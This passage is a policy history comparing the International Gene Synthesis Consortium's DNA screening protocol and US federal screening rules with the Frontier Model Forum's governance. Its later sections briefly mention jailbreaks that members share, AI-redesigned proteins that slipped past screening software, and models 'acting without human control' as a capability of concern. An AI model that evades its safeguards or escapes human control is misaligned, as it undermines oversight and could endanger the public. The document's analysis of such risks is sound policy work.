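Members screen customers by establishing who the buyer is and whether they may receive the gene, following the guidelines of the country concerned. They pay special attention to orders for genes from organisms on the Select Agent List. Under the third part, record keeping, members must keep all screening, customer and order records for at least eight years. American prosecutors have eight years to charge someone with possessing a biological agent without a reasonable justification, so the records should still be available if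 a court needs them.

Accounts differ on the fourth part, which covers refusing and reporting orders. In the announcement, the companies "reserve the right" to refuse any order and to notify the authorities. Tucker describes firmer duties, under which a member must reject any order that encodes a complete infectious virus or a working toxin from the Select Agent List. If closer checks on a customer give grounds for suspicion, the member must also refuse the order and tell the FBI or another police authority. The difference matters because almost any business may already turn away a customer, so reserving the right adds nothing. According to Terrill, none of the five had ever needed to report an order to the FBI by September 2010.

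A refused customer could also try another supplier. Tucker wanted companies to warn one another about refused orders, but they were reluctant to share customer information because of antitrust law and trade secrets.

In the last part of the protocol, members promise to obey all laws on making, possessing, shipping, exporting and importing synthetic genes. They already had to obey those laws, so this part fails Potoski and Prakash's test of a voluntary programme.

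### Two orders

Suppose a university biologist orders the human insulin gene through a member's website. The company confirms her name and university and makes sure that she is allowed to receive the gene. Its software compares the sequence, and the proteins it could produce, with the databases. The closest matches are insulin genes from humans and other animals, and none comes from a disease-causing organism, so no expert has to review the order. The company makes the gene, ships it and keeps the records for eight years.

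Blue Heron's handling of an order in July 2009 illustrates what happens after a match. A Japanese government laboratory asked for about 30 per cent of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever and which scientists had discovered in Zambia only the previous September. The order came four months before the protocol, but Blue Heron was already using the same basic steps. Its screening flagged the sequence, and staff then looked at what the laboratory wanted and why. The order was for two genes that code for coat proteins, presumably for vaccine work. Blue Heron judged it legitimate and filled it.

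A buyer with no connection to biology who ordered the same two genes and could not explain why would have failed at this stage. The protocol allowed the company to refuse the order and call the FBI. By Tucker's account, the company would have had to refuse any order for an entire infectious virus on the Select Agent List, even from a government laboratory.

### The government's guidance

Eight days after the IGSC's announcement, the US government published a draft of its own guidelines. The draft was less strict than the companies' existing practice in two ways. It covered only DNA longer than 200 base pairs (pairs of letters on the two strands). It also recommended a method called Best Match, which flags an order only if it resembles something on the Select Agent List more closely than it resembles anything else.

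The Lujo order shows the problem with Best Match. The closest match to a Lujo gene is Lujo virus itself, and newly discovered haemorrhagic fever viruses were not on the Select Agent List. Software that used Best Match with that list alone would have let the order through without review. The virus that causes SARS was not on the list either, because the government had left it off to avoid hampering public health research.

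In January 2010 the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a workshop on the government's draft rules. Participants called the 200-base-pair limit arbitrary and Best Match weaker than either industry standard. One warned that companies that had argued for fast, cheap screening would use a government endorsement to justify it, and that their competitors would follow. Here the government's rules seemed more likely than the industry's to lower the standard.

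The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) received 22 responses before publishing the final text, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, on 13 October 2010. HHS agreed that the 200-base-pair limit had no scientific basis, noted that most suppliers already screened everything, and extended the guidance to all orders of double-stranded DNA. It left out short single strands, known as oligonucleotides, because building a dangerous organism from them was harder and screening them would burden suppliers.

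HHS kept Best Match. It argued that nobody yet had clear criteria for deciding which unlisted genes were dangerous, so companies would apply a broader rule inconsistently. This is a fair point. HHS also let suppliers use any method they judged as good or better, and praised companies that already looked beyond the official lists. This made Best Match a minimum and reduced the risk that careful companies would feel pressure to do less.

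| Subject | IGSC protocol, 2009 | US guidance, 2010 | The IGSC text is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to screen | Every synthetic gene order, in full | Every order of double-stranded DNA | About equal, and stricter than the draft guidance |
| Dangerous sequences | Several national lists, plus a search of public databases | Select Agent List, plus the US export control list for foreign orders | Stricter |
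| What triggers a review | Any match associated with disease | A best match to a listed organism or toxin | Stricter |
| Proteins the DNA could make | Screen them | Screen them | Equal |
| Customer checks | Identity and clearance, following national guidelines | Names, addresses, affiliation, lists of barred parties and examples of warning signs | Vaguer, so probably looser |
| Records | Eight years | Eight years | Equal |
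| Refusal and reporting | A duty in some cases (Tucker), or a right (the companies) | Contact the government if doubts remain | Stricter or looser, depending on the account |
| Other laws | Obey them | Obey them | Equal |
| Who should follow it | Five member companies | All suppliers, commercial or not | Narrower |

According to EBRC, the 2010 guidance recommended translating each ordered DNA sequence into protein sequences in all six reading frames, the six ways to divide its two strands into the three-letter units that cells read.

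The guidance was most useful on screening customers. HHS listed warning signs, such as a buyer who is evasive about their identity, offers to pay more than the usual price or asks the company to mislabel the package. It dropped unusually large or repeated orders from the draft list after customers and suppliers said such orders were normal. HHS recommended that suppliers run extra checks on buyers without an institution, such as hobbyists, rather than refuse them automatically. Some respondents asked for a way to contest refused orders, but HHS declined because suppliers could already turn down business for many reasons.

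Neither the consortium's protocol nor the HHS guidance was legally binding, but the companies had promised to follow their protocol, while HHS could only recommend its guidance. The consortium could therefore claim that its members had committed to more on sequence screening than the government asked of anyone. The government had the stronger claim to an open process, because anyone could read and comment on its draft before it became final.

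Guidance also gave companies some legal protection. If a terrorist used a supplier's DNA, victims might sue, arguing that a reasonable company would have spotted the warning signs. American courts generally treat compliance with official guidance as evidence of care rather than a complete defence, so Tucker probably went too far in arguing that a company that followed government guidelines would be safe from such a claim. Still, even limited protection helps to explain why suppliers welcomed the draft.

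In his testimony, Terrill suggested that governments might require proof of good screening practice whenever researchers bought synthetic genes with public money. NIH had used the same kind of condition to enforce its recombinant DNA rules in the 1970s. Such a requirement would have helped the IGSC's members, who already screened, compete with rivals that did not. Terrill also asked governments to support a central database of dangerous sequences and to consider paying for independent screening software.

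### Later versions

The consortium updated the protocol in 2017 and announced the new version on 3 January 2018 in *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products* (2018). According to the announcement, suppliers could use the updated protocol to meet requirements for evaluating sequences, vetting customers and handling data, and to comply with the HHS guidance. Terrill had promised in 2010 that all five members would adopt that guidance in full and work its details into the protocol. The members may have followed the guidance in practice long before the 2017 update.

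The consortium has evidently revised its rules again since then. Blue Heron's *Sequence Screening* describes the IGSC's guidelines as designed to comply with Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on artificial intelligence. Blue Heron also directs customers to the federal screening framework of April 2024. Another supplier, Elegen, uses software and staff to sort every order into IGSC risk levels, according to its *Biosecurity Screening*. The companies' 2009 announcement did not mention risk levels, so the consortium may have added them later. In 2009 its protocol was ahead of the government's draft on sequence screening, but the companies have presented both later versions as ways to comply with federal documents.

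## Gene synthesis screening in practice and the move towards law, 2010–2026

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) has revised its screening protocol at least three times since 2009, mostly to make it stricter. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes each version. In 2017 the consortium began to require yearly updates of its private database of regulated pathogens, and members promised to supply DNA from those pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industry laboratories. In May 2020 it recommended screening pools of oligonucleotides, the short single strands that the 2010 government guidance had left out. In September 2024, version 3.0 barred members from selling DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers without identifying the final users. It still required members to keep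 records for eight years, although by then the government required only three.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines for recombinant DNA after 1978, as experiments made the danger look smaller. Gene synthesis companies had no such reassurance, and in January 2018 Canadian virologists reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, which had been thought infeasible for such a large virus. Stricter rules for gene synthesis were a reasonable response, but they help only if suppliers follow them, and it is hard to find out how many do.

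### How much of the market screens

The often-quoted figure of 80 per cent for the consortium's market share comes from a 2009 claim by its five founders about their capacity to make genes. The claim did not count screened orders or suppliers, and it excluded oligonucleotides, which most suppliers sold at the time.

In *Competitive Compliance*, a paper in favour of compulsory screening, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) say only that the IGSC represents the majority of world capacity. They also report an expert estimate that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. This estimate may be derived from the old claim that the IGSC represents 80 per cent of capacity, rather than from a new measurement. If so, someone has treated a figure for capacity as a figure for orders.

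Screening coverage looks much lower when measured by number of companies rather than by capacity, because a few large companies hold most of the capacity. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it.

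Capacity shows roughly how much ordinary trade the rules cover. For security, the number of companies outside the rules matters more, because a buyer with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier. On that basis, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, of getting more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

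The consortium has grown well beyond its five American and European founders. Its members now include two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Recruiting them is a real achievement for a private body, because China has no national screening guidance and has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers, by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The American government had less success there, as only one Chinese company had declared by January 2026 that it followed the government's screening framework, according to Hovde and colleagues.

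Screening is weakest among smaller companies. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research institute, found that American suppliers widely followed the voluntary guidance. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

### Joining, checking and punishment

*Next steps for access to safe, secure DNA synthesis* describes an "extensive onboarding process" for companies that want to join the IGSC. The process also helps newcomers build a screening system. The consortium therefore checks firms before admitting them, which should help keep out those that only want to benefit from its reputation.

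Checks after admission are weaker. EBRC reported in 2022 that members did not have to retake the screening test. Software, staff and databases all change, so a company that passed ten years ago may screen quite differently today. Retesting still does not seem to be required. Epstein and colleagues describe the 2024 protocol's rules on customers, sequences, records, refusals and legal compliance, but they mention no retest, outside audit or penalty. They also mention no expulsion in their account of the consortium's history.

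The IGSC's empty disciplinary record could mean that every member has behaved well since 2009, or that nobody has looked closely enough. Responsible Care also had an empty record, even though its members lagged behind non-members. Researchers cannot do a comparable study of the IGSC because suppliers do not publish how many orders they flag or refuse.

Publishing such figures would carry a risk. FINRA helps investors by naming offenders, but a list of DNA suppliers with poor screening would also help people trying to buy dangerous sequences. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which companies might let an order through. That aim is sensible, but it means the public has to rely on an independent inspector with access to the undisclosed information, and the consortium has no such inspector.

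A few outsiders have tested the screening. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* reports that its researchers received a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome at a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past suppliers' screening software in computer tests, though it did not show that the designs would be dangerous.

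Screening companies wrote and shipped fixes before the *Science* study appeared, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times. No regulator could have written and approved a rule in that time, so the episode is good evidence that self-governance is flexible, as its defenders claim. But a fix protects only the suppliers that install it, and someone has to pay for the next one. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that advances in AI may already have left many screening protocols inadequate without further patches.

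### What screening costs

The main cost of screening is paying staff to review flagged orders. Software adds little, since free screening programs are available, including one that NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, began developing with the World Economic Forum. As Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019), a close match takes up the time of a "highly-paid employee", and this cost stays much the same while the price of genes keeps falling.

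Suppose, for illustration, that one order in a hundred needs a review and that each review costs $200 in staff time, an average of $2 per order. If the typical order sells for $1,000, reviews cost 0.2 per cent of sales, and a supplier would gain little by skipping them. If the price falls to $100, they cost 2 per cent. A supplier that makes $5 profit on a $100 order could then make $7 by skipping reviews, or cut its price by $2 and still earn as much as before. It would also keep the sales that a careful rival turns away.

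Falling synthesis prices weaken the argument from 2010 that screening was too cheap for companies to undercut competitors by skipping it. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* warns that companies that screen will find it harder to compete as prices fall. But Hovde and colleagues point out that small companies often sell long or difficult sequences that are expensive to make, so screening is a small part of their costs. The temptation to skip screening should be greatest in the bulk market, where customers compare prices.

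Nearly all the suppliers and customers whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed named uncertainty about what counts as "good enough" screening as the largest cost. Suppliers cannot tell whether they are spending more than their rivals, and scientists do not know which orders will prompt questions or what paperwork they will need to answer them.

The public stands to gain far more from screening than the companies do. A British analysis put the security benefits of a compulsory scheme at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. That estimate deserves only moderate confidence, because it depends on guesses about the odds of a disaster that has never happened. But the company that spent the £1 would receive almost none of the benefit, so companies' goodwill is a poor basis for the system.

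### Why suppliers asked for a law

In July 2026 Jason Gammack, chief executive of the American DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, argued in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that his industry needed compulsory rules. He called the IGSC's protocol useful but "largely an honor system", in which responsible companies agree how to behave and ask one another to comply. Screening delays some orders and occasionally loses a company a sale. A supplier that skips screening may win that sale, and Gammack argued that someone would eventually decide the money mattered more than screening.

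He adds that one supplier's failure can undo everyone else's work. The nuclear industry had the same worry after Three Mile Island, and DNA suppliers seem to share it. Industry representatives quoted by Hovde and colleagues feared that even a near miss could ruin the whole industry's reputation.

Gammack wants regulation to include audits and real consequences, and describes a regulation without them as "a voluntary guideline wearing a government-issued name tag". He wants objective standards for deciding which customers are legitimate, since companies now rely partly on personal judgement. He prefers one federal standard to separate state rules, which would be awkward to run and easy to avoid.

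The Industrial Biotechnology Association had welcomed federal oversight in the 1980s for similar reasons, but it opposed a new law, whereas Gammack and many of his competitors want one. The American companies Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed screening bills. They would gain from such a law because it would make their rivals pay for screening, as they already do. The argument for it can still be right, since removing the reward for carelessness would benefit the public as well as careful companies.

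In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening and record keeping (reproduced in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). According to ChinaTalk, the supporters included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They had reason to worry, because AI may make dangerous sequences easier to design. They could also support such a law easily, since the burden would fall on DNA suppliers and hardly at all on AI developers.

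Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly designed law could protect large companies from smaller rivals, because large companies find it easier to comply with regulation. They recommend public technical standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers could buy screening they cannot afford to build themselves.

Hovde and colleagues think the danger is slight. About four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control much of the bulk market, but they compete fiercely, and economies of scale are a far bigger barrier to newcomers than screening is. Small suppliers can screen orders with free software. Regulators could also require less paperwork from a start-up that already knows each of its customers well.

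This argument is persuasive about the cost of screening, but less so about who decides which sequences count as dangerous, how many false alarms are acceptable and what proof a company must show. Large suppliers can send experts to every meeting where officials discuss these details. The same paper also recommends compulsory screening as a way to help American companies compete with cheaper Chinese ones. That may be good policy, but it means commercial advantage is already part of the case for the law.

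### From guidance to a condition of funding

HHS had promised in 2010 to review its guidance regularly. It began a review in 2018, let it lapse and started again in August 2020. Many respondents said that the cost of screening had risen as a share of the price of DNA. They also said that suppliers were applying the guidance inconsistently because the government had not provided a list of dangerous sequences.

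The revised guidance of October 2023 was still voluntary but far broader than the first. It covered RNA as well as DNA, single strands as well as double strands, and sequences as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). It also covered dangerous genes from organisms that were not on any official list, and made recommendations to research institutions, resellers and makers of benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

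California moved faster than the federal government. In August 2022 it passed AB 1963, which requires the California State University system to write purchasing rules that favour suppliers with safeguards, and asks the University of California to do the same. The law directs the universities to consider adopting the IGSC's criteria. This made a private protocol a reference point for public purchasing, but only for universities and with no inspection of suppliers.

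President Biden's executive order on AI, also issued in October 2023, directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework and directed agencies to make compliance a condition of research funding. OSTP released the framework on 29 April 2024, according to the official notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Epstein and colleagues treat that version as a draft and date the final one to September 2024, which is why both dates are in use. In response to comments, OSTP narrowed the framework's coverage between April and September from any sequence found only in a regulated organism to only genes known to make such an organism harmful.

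The framework was to take effect in two stages. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened every stretch of 200 nucleotides and checked the legitimacy of customers whose orders raised concern. From 13 October 2026, suppliers would have to screen every stretch of 50 nucleotides, assess related orders together, and also screen for harmful sequences from unlisted organisms.

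Suppliers qualified by declaring that they complied. The order had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests, but neither had done so when President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government's scheme was therefore also an honour system. Its one improvement was that a researcher who bought from a supplier that had not qualified could in principle lose a grant.

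On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also called for stronger enforcement and a way to cover research without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts such research at an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens.

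The 90 days ended in early August 2025 with no replacement framework. Commentators disagree about what applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues say that Trump's order countermanded the funding requirement, whereas Hovde and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that federally funded researchers still had to buy from companies that screened. The official notice says that agencies will revise or replace the framework, but not that they have suspended it.

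The confusion lasted until the second stage was due on 13 October 2026. On 2 October, Ram (2026) wrote in Law360, a legal news service, that companies would have to start flagging sequences by what they do rather than by what they resemble. The government had promised guidance on how to do that before the deadline but had not issued it. The White House replaced the whole framework 23 days after the deadline, so the new requirement probably changed little in practice.

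| Date | Federal measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | First HHS guidance | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | Revised HHS guidance | Voluntary |
| April 2024, revised September 2024 | OSTP framework | Condition of research funding, planned from 26 April 2025 |
| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Orders a replacement within 90 days |
| 13 October 2026 | Date for the framework's second stage | Overtaken within weeks |
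| 5 November 2026 | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Condition of research funding, in full force from October 2027 |

### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, 15 months late, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the conditions. A supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with NIST-verified software. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, as the IGSC's members do.

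NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them. The consortium never had this independent checking. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified software has approved, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

Anyone who violates the policy can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police their own purchases, as they did under the NIH Guidelines in the 1970s.

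*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s coverage, reports American specialists' reactions to the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but thought some of its important terms were vague. Gronvall noted that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that it encourages but does not require makers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for them.

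The policy's largest gap is that it does not bind companies, laboratories or individuals that spend their own money. The NIH Guidelines had the same gap in 1976, and fifty years later the government still relied on grant conditions because no law required screening. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may well find it simpler to screen everyone, but suppliers with only privately funded customers have no such reason to screen. A later president can also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

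### Bills in Congress and the states

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, would close the gap. Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on 29 January 2026, and Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, and order a review of which federal agencies have authority over biosecurity and where there are gaps.

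The duty would apply to every supplier that sells to American customers, wherever the supplier is based. It would no longer depend on how customers are funded, so a supplier could not avoid it by not selling to universities. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that the bill provides for audits and tests in which examiners try to defeat the screening. Mehta and Hopkins credit the bill with a concrete enforcement mechanism, which the consortium's protocol lacks.

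A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November. By then, NTI was urging the sponsors to combine them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the text.

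Support from both parties and much of the industry has not been enough so far. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening in the four years from 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, but their list includes letters, strategies and bills that did not pass. The increase is therefore evidence of political attention, but not of binding rules.

In California, Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced AB 1864 on 11 February 2026. Unlike AB 1963, it would require screening within the state, but it was still a proposal when Gammack wrote in July. New York legislators also have a bill. State laws could put pressure on Congress, because a company facing several different state laws will usually prefer a single federal one.

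### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Britain published screening guidance on 8 October 2024. It resembles the American guidance of 2023 and addresses customers as well as suppliers. Under the British guidance, suppliers should verify every customer and ask for updated details every 18 months. Compliance is voluntary, and Mehta and Hopkins note that Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition to enforce it.

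The European Commission went further in the Biotech Act it proposed on 16 December 2025. Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union would have to screen. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and a violation could cost a company up to 5 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue. The proposal does not yet bind anyone, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

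New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory and leave a regulator to work out the procedure. It has stalled because of its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which are far more controversial than DNA screening.

American rules may matter most for suppliers outside the United States. Buyers in the United States account for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think that a requirement on everyone who sells to these buyers could cover roughly half of global orders. The November policy will cover fewer orders because it applies only to buyers with federal research money.

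### Did the consortium delay the law or prepare it?

The federal advisory board that called for compulsory screening in 2006 also wanted research funding tied to the use of suppliers that met common standards. The first policy to set this condition with independent checks came almost twenty years later. Self-governance may have contributed to the delay. When officials chose voluntary guidelines in 2007, they could point to companies that were already screening. In 2010, Issues in Science and Technology published a case for that approach, and Gronvall argued that the government should resist calls for stricter oversight. The claim to cover 80 per cent of capacity must also have made the remaining problem look small.

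Industry has opposed legislation in at least one documented case. In 2021 a Maryland bill would have required suppliers to obtain state certification, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for operating without it. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, objected that the subject needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws, though no binding federal regulation existed at the time. The sponsor withdrew the bill. But the council represents technology companies in only one state, and the IGSC had no evident part in the opposition.

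The consortium's own conduct suggests that it favoured regulation. In 2010 its lawyer suggested that governments make good screening a condition of publicly funded purchases, which is broadly what the 2024 framework and the 2026 policy do. Epstein and colleagues report that even the short-lived consortium of 2006 had hoped sensible regulation would come before anything went wrong. Government caused most of the later delays by letting its reviews, standards and deadlines slip.

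On balance, the consortium did more to prepare for legislation than to delay it. By 2022 legislators could point universities to a working protocol, and by 2026 officials knew from years of practice that companies could screen customers and sequences without halting research. Gronvall's position also changed with that experience. By 2019 she wanted all federally funded researchers to buy from companies that followed the guidelines, and in 2021 she testified in support of the Maryland bill.

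## The Frontier Model Forum and its members' conduct, 2023–2026

Gene synthesis companies had a screening protocol ready when they announced their consortium in 2009, whereas the AI companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum began with a promise to develop shared safety standards. On 21 July 2023 seven companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments on AI, including one to set up or join a forum for that purpose. Five days later four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the Forum. Amazon and Meta, which had made the same commitments, joined in May 2024.

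### Members, money and control

In the launch announcement on Google's blog, the founders offered membership to companies that developed and deployed frontier models, were strongly committed to safety and would take part in joint work. They defined a frontier model as one that exceeded the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition excluded every existing model. The current definition fixes the problem by comparing a model with those in wide use for at least a year.

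The entry criteria have also become more exact. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must review safety throughout a model's life and support outside evaluations and independent research. It must take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

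Each of the six members has one representative on the board, and most of the representatives work on policy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists, among others, Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs. Chris Meserole, the executive director, runs the organisation from day to day.

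In *Our purpose*, the Frontier Model Forum's founders promised to set up an advisory board within months, with outside members from a range of backgrounds. In 2024 the Forum still expected a global advisory board to inform its work, but its current description of its governance doesn't mention one. Outside biosafety experts do attend its working groups, where they can advise the companies but not outvote them.

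The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members contributed equally, each would have paid $500,000 in 2025, a trivial sum for companies of their size. The total pays for meetings and reports, but it would cover little of the cost of inspecting six AI developers.

The Frontier Model Forum's policy is not to lobby, although its members lobby on their own account. The Forum does give the government its views. Its *Publications* page lists a response to the Trump administration's request for ideas on an AI action plan, several comments on draft federal standards, and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. American disclosure law does not count invited testimony or replies to a public request for comment as lobbying, so the Forum can reasonably claim to keep to its policy.

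### Reports and grants

By September 2026 the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Many concern safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual steps. A developer identifies the worst risks, sets a capability threshold for each, tests its models against them, and adds safeguards when a model crosses a threshold.

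Suppose a developer fears that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer sets a written threshold for how much help would be unacceptable without extra protections, and tests each new model with questions about laboratory work. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds protections, such as filters on risky biology questions, before releasing it. The same company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether the filters are good enough.

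Each of the six members has published a framework that lists cyberattacks among its main risks. The Forum's reports compare and explain this practice but do not prescribe it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), for example, offers "a field-wide perspective, not a description of any single organization's methodologies". The reports therefore show what developers tend to do, but not which developers do less.

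The Forum's reports openly identify unsettled questions. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) leaves open how developers should choose a baseline. A company will find less added danger if it compares its new model with rivals' models already on sale than if it compares it with a textbook. The report also acknowledges that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires public discussion and a wide range of views, which a board of six company representatives can't supply.

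The Forum's four founders set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay for outside research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined them, as did three philanthropic organisations: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The Forum put the fund's size at more than $10 million and later at $12 million. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave just over $5.2 million to 11, which leaves less than $3 million of the $12 million.

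One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with photographs or microscope images. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that developed the test, now makes it available to companies, regulators and academics. This is useful because developers can use the same test to judge whether their models are approaching a threshold for biological risk.

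The choice of grantees has moved closer to the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes an outside body, the Meridian Institute, as being in charge and working independently. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over. It chose the second group of grantees from more than 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions "a rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers. The grantees included Apollo Research and FAR.AI, which also study whether companies' models are safe. An organisation that hopes for another grant has a reason to avoid criticising the donors, though no evidence suggests that the Forum favoured friendly researchers.

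### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to warn one another about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, and clues about who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks, or acting without human control.

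If Anthropic discovers that a certain kind of coded message gets its model to explain how to make a toxin, the same method may well work on Google's and Meta's models. Under the agreement, Anthropic can tell those companies' safety teams before the method becomes public, so they can test their models and block it.

Only members receive the information, and the Forum keeps it confidential. Members may use it for nine safety or security purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for emergencies, so a company should not use a rival's warning to build a better product. The Forum and the members' lawyers spent about a year on the scope and the legal protections, including protection against antitrust claims. This work was useful because DNA suppliers had cited antitrust law as a reason not to warn one another about customers they had refused.

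The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. Members had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum did not say how many warnings members had exchanged, who had sent them or what anyone had fixed.

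Some of the secrecy is sensible, since a published list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Publishing only the number of warnings sent and flaws fixed would be much less risky, and would show outsiders whether members were using the agreement. Sharing is voluntary, so a member could in principle receive everyone else's warnings for years without sending any.

### What the Forum requires

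The Forum's requirements bind only its six members, who train many of the world's most capable models. The member list it published in May 2026 did not include xAI or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon be able to do what its own most dangerous models could. Once other developers catch up, a consortium of the leading companies no longer covers all the models that pose a given danger.

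Membership does not clearly require companies to do anything they would not do otherwise. The most substantial step all six have taken is publishing a safety framework, but they had also promised governments they would do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just before the Paris summit that governments had set as the deadline. The Forum's discussions may still have improved the frameworks' contents.

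The Forum's closest thing to a binding safety rule is in its entry criteria. Members must show that they have review processes and that these "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A company meets this condition if it could decide to delay a release, even if it never does. The clause covers only deployment, so it does not apply to training or to dangerous experiments inside the company.

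The criteria, briefs and technical reports do not provide for inspecting companies after they join, or for penalizing or expelling them. The Forum has published neither its charter nor the full text of the information-sharing agreement, and either could contain firmer terms. But a secret penalty would not reassure the public, and the Forum has never announced disciplining a member. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium also has weak checks after admission, but unlike the Forum, it has a common protocol that a member could break.

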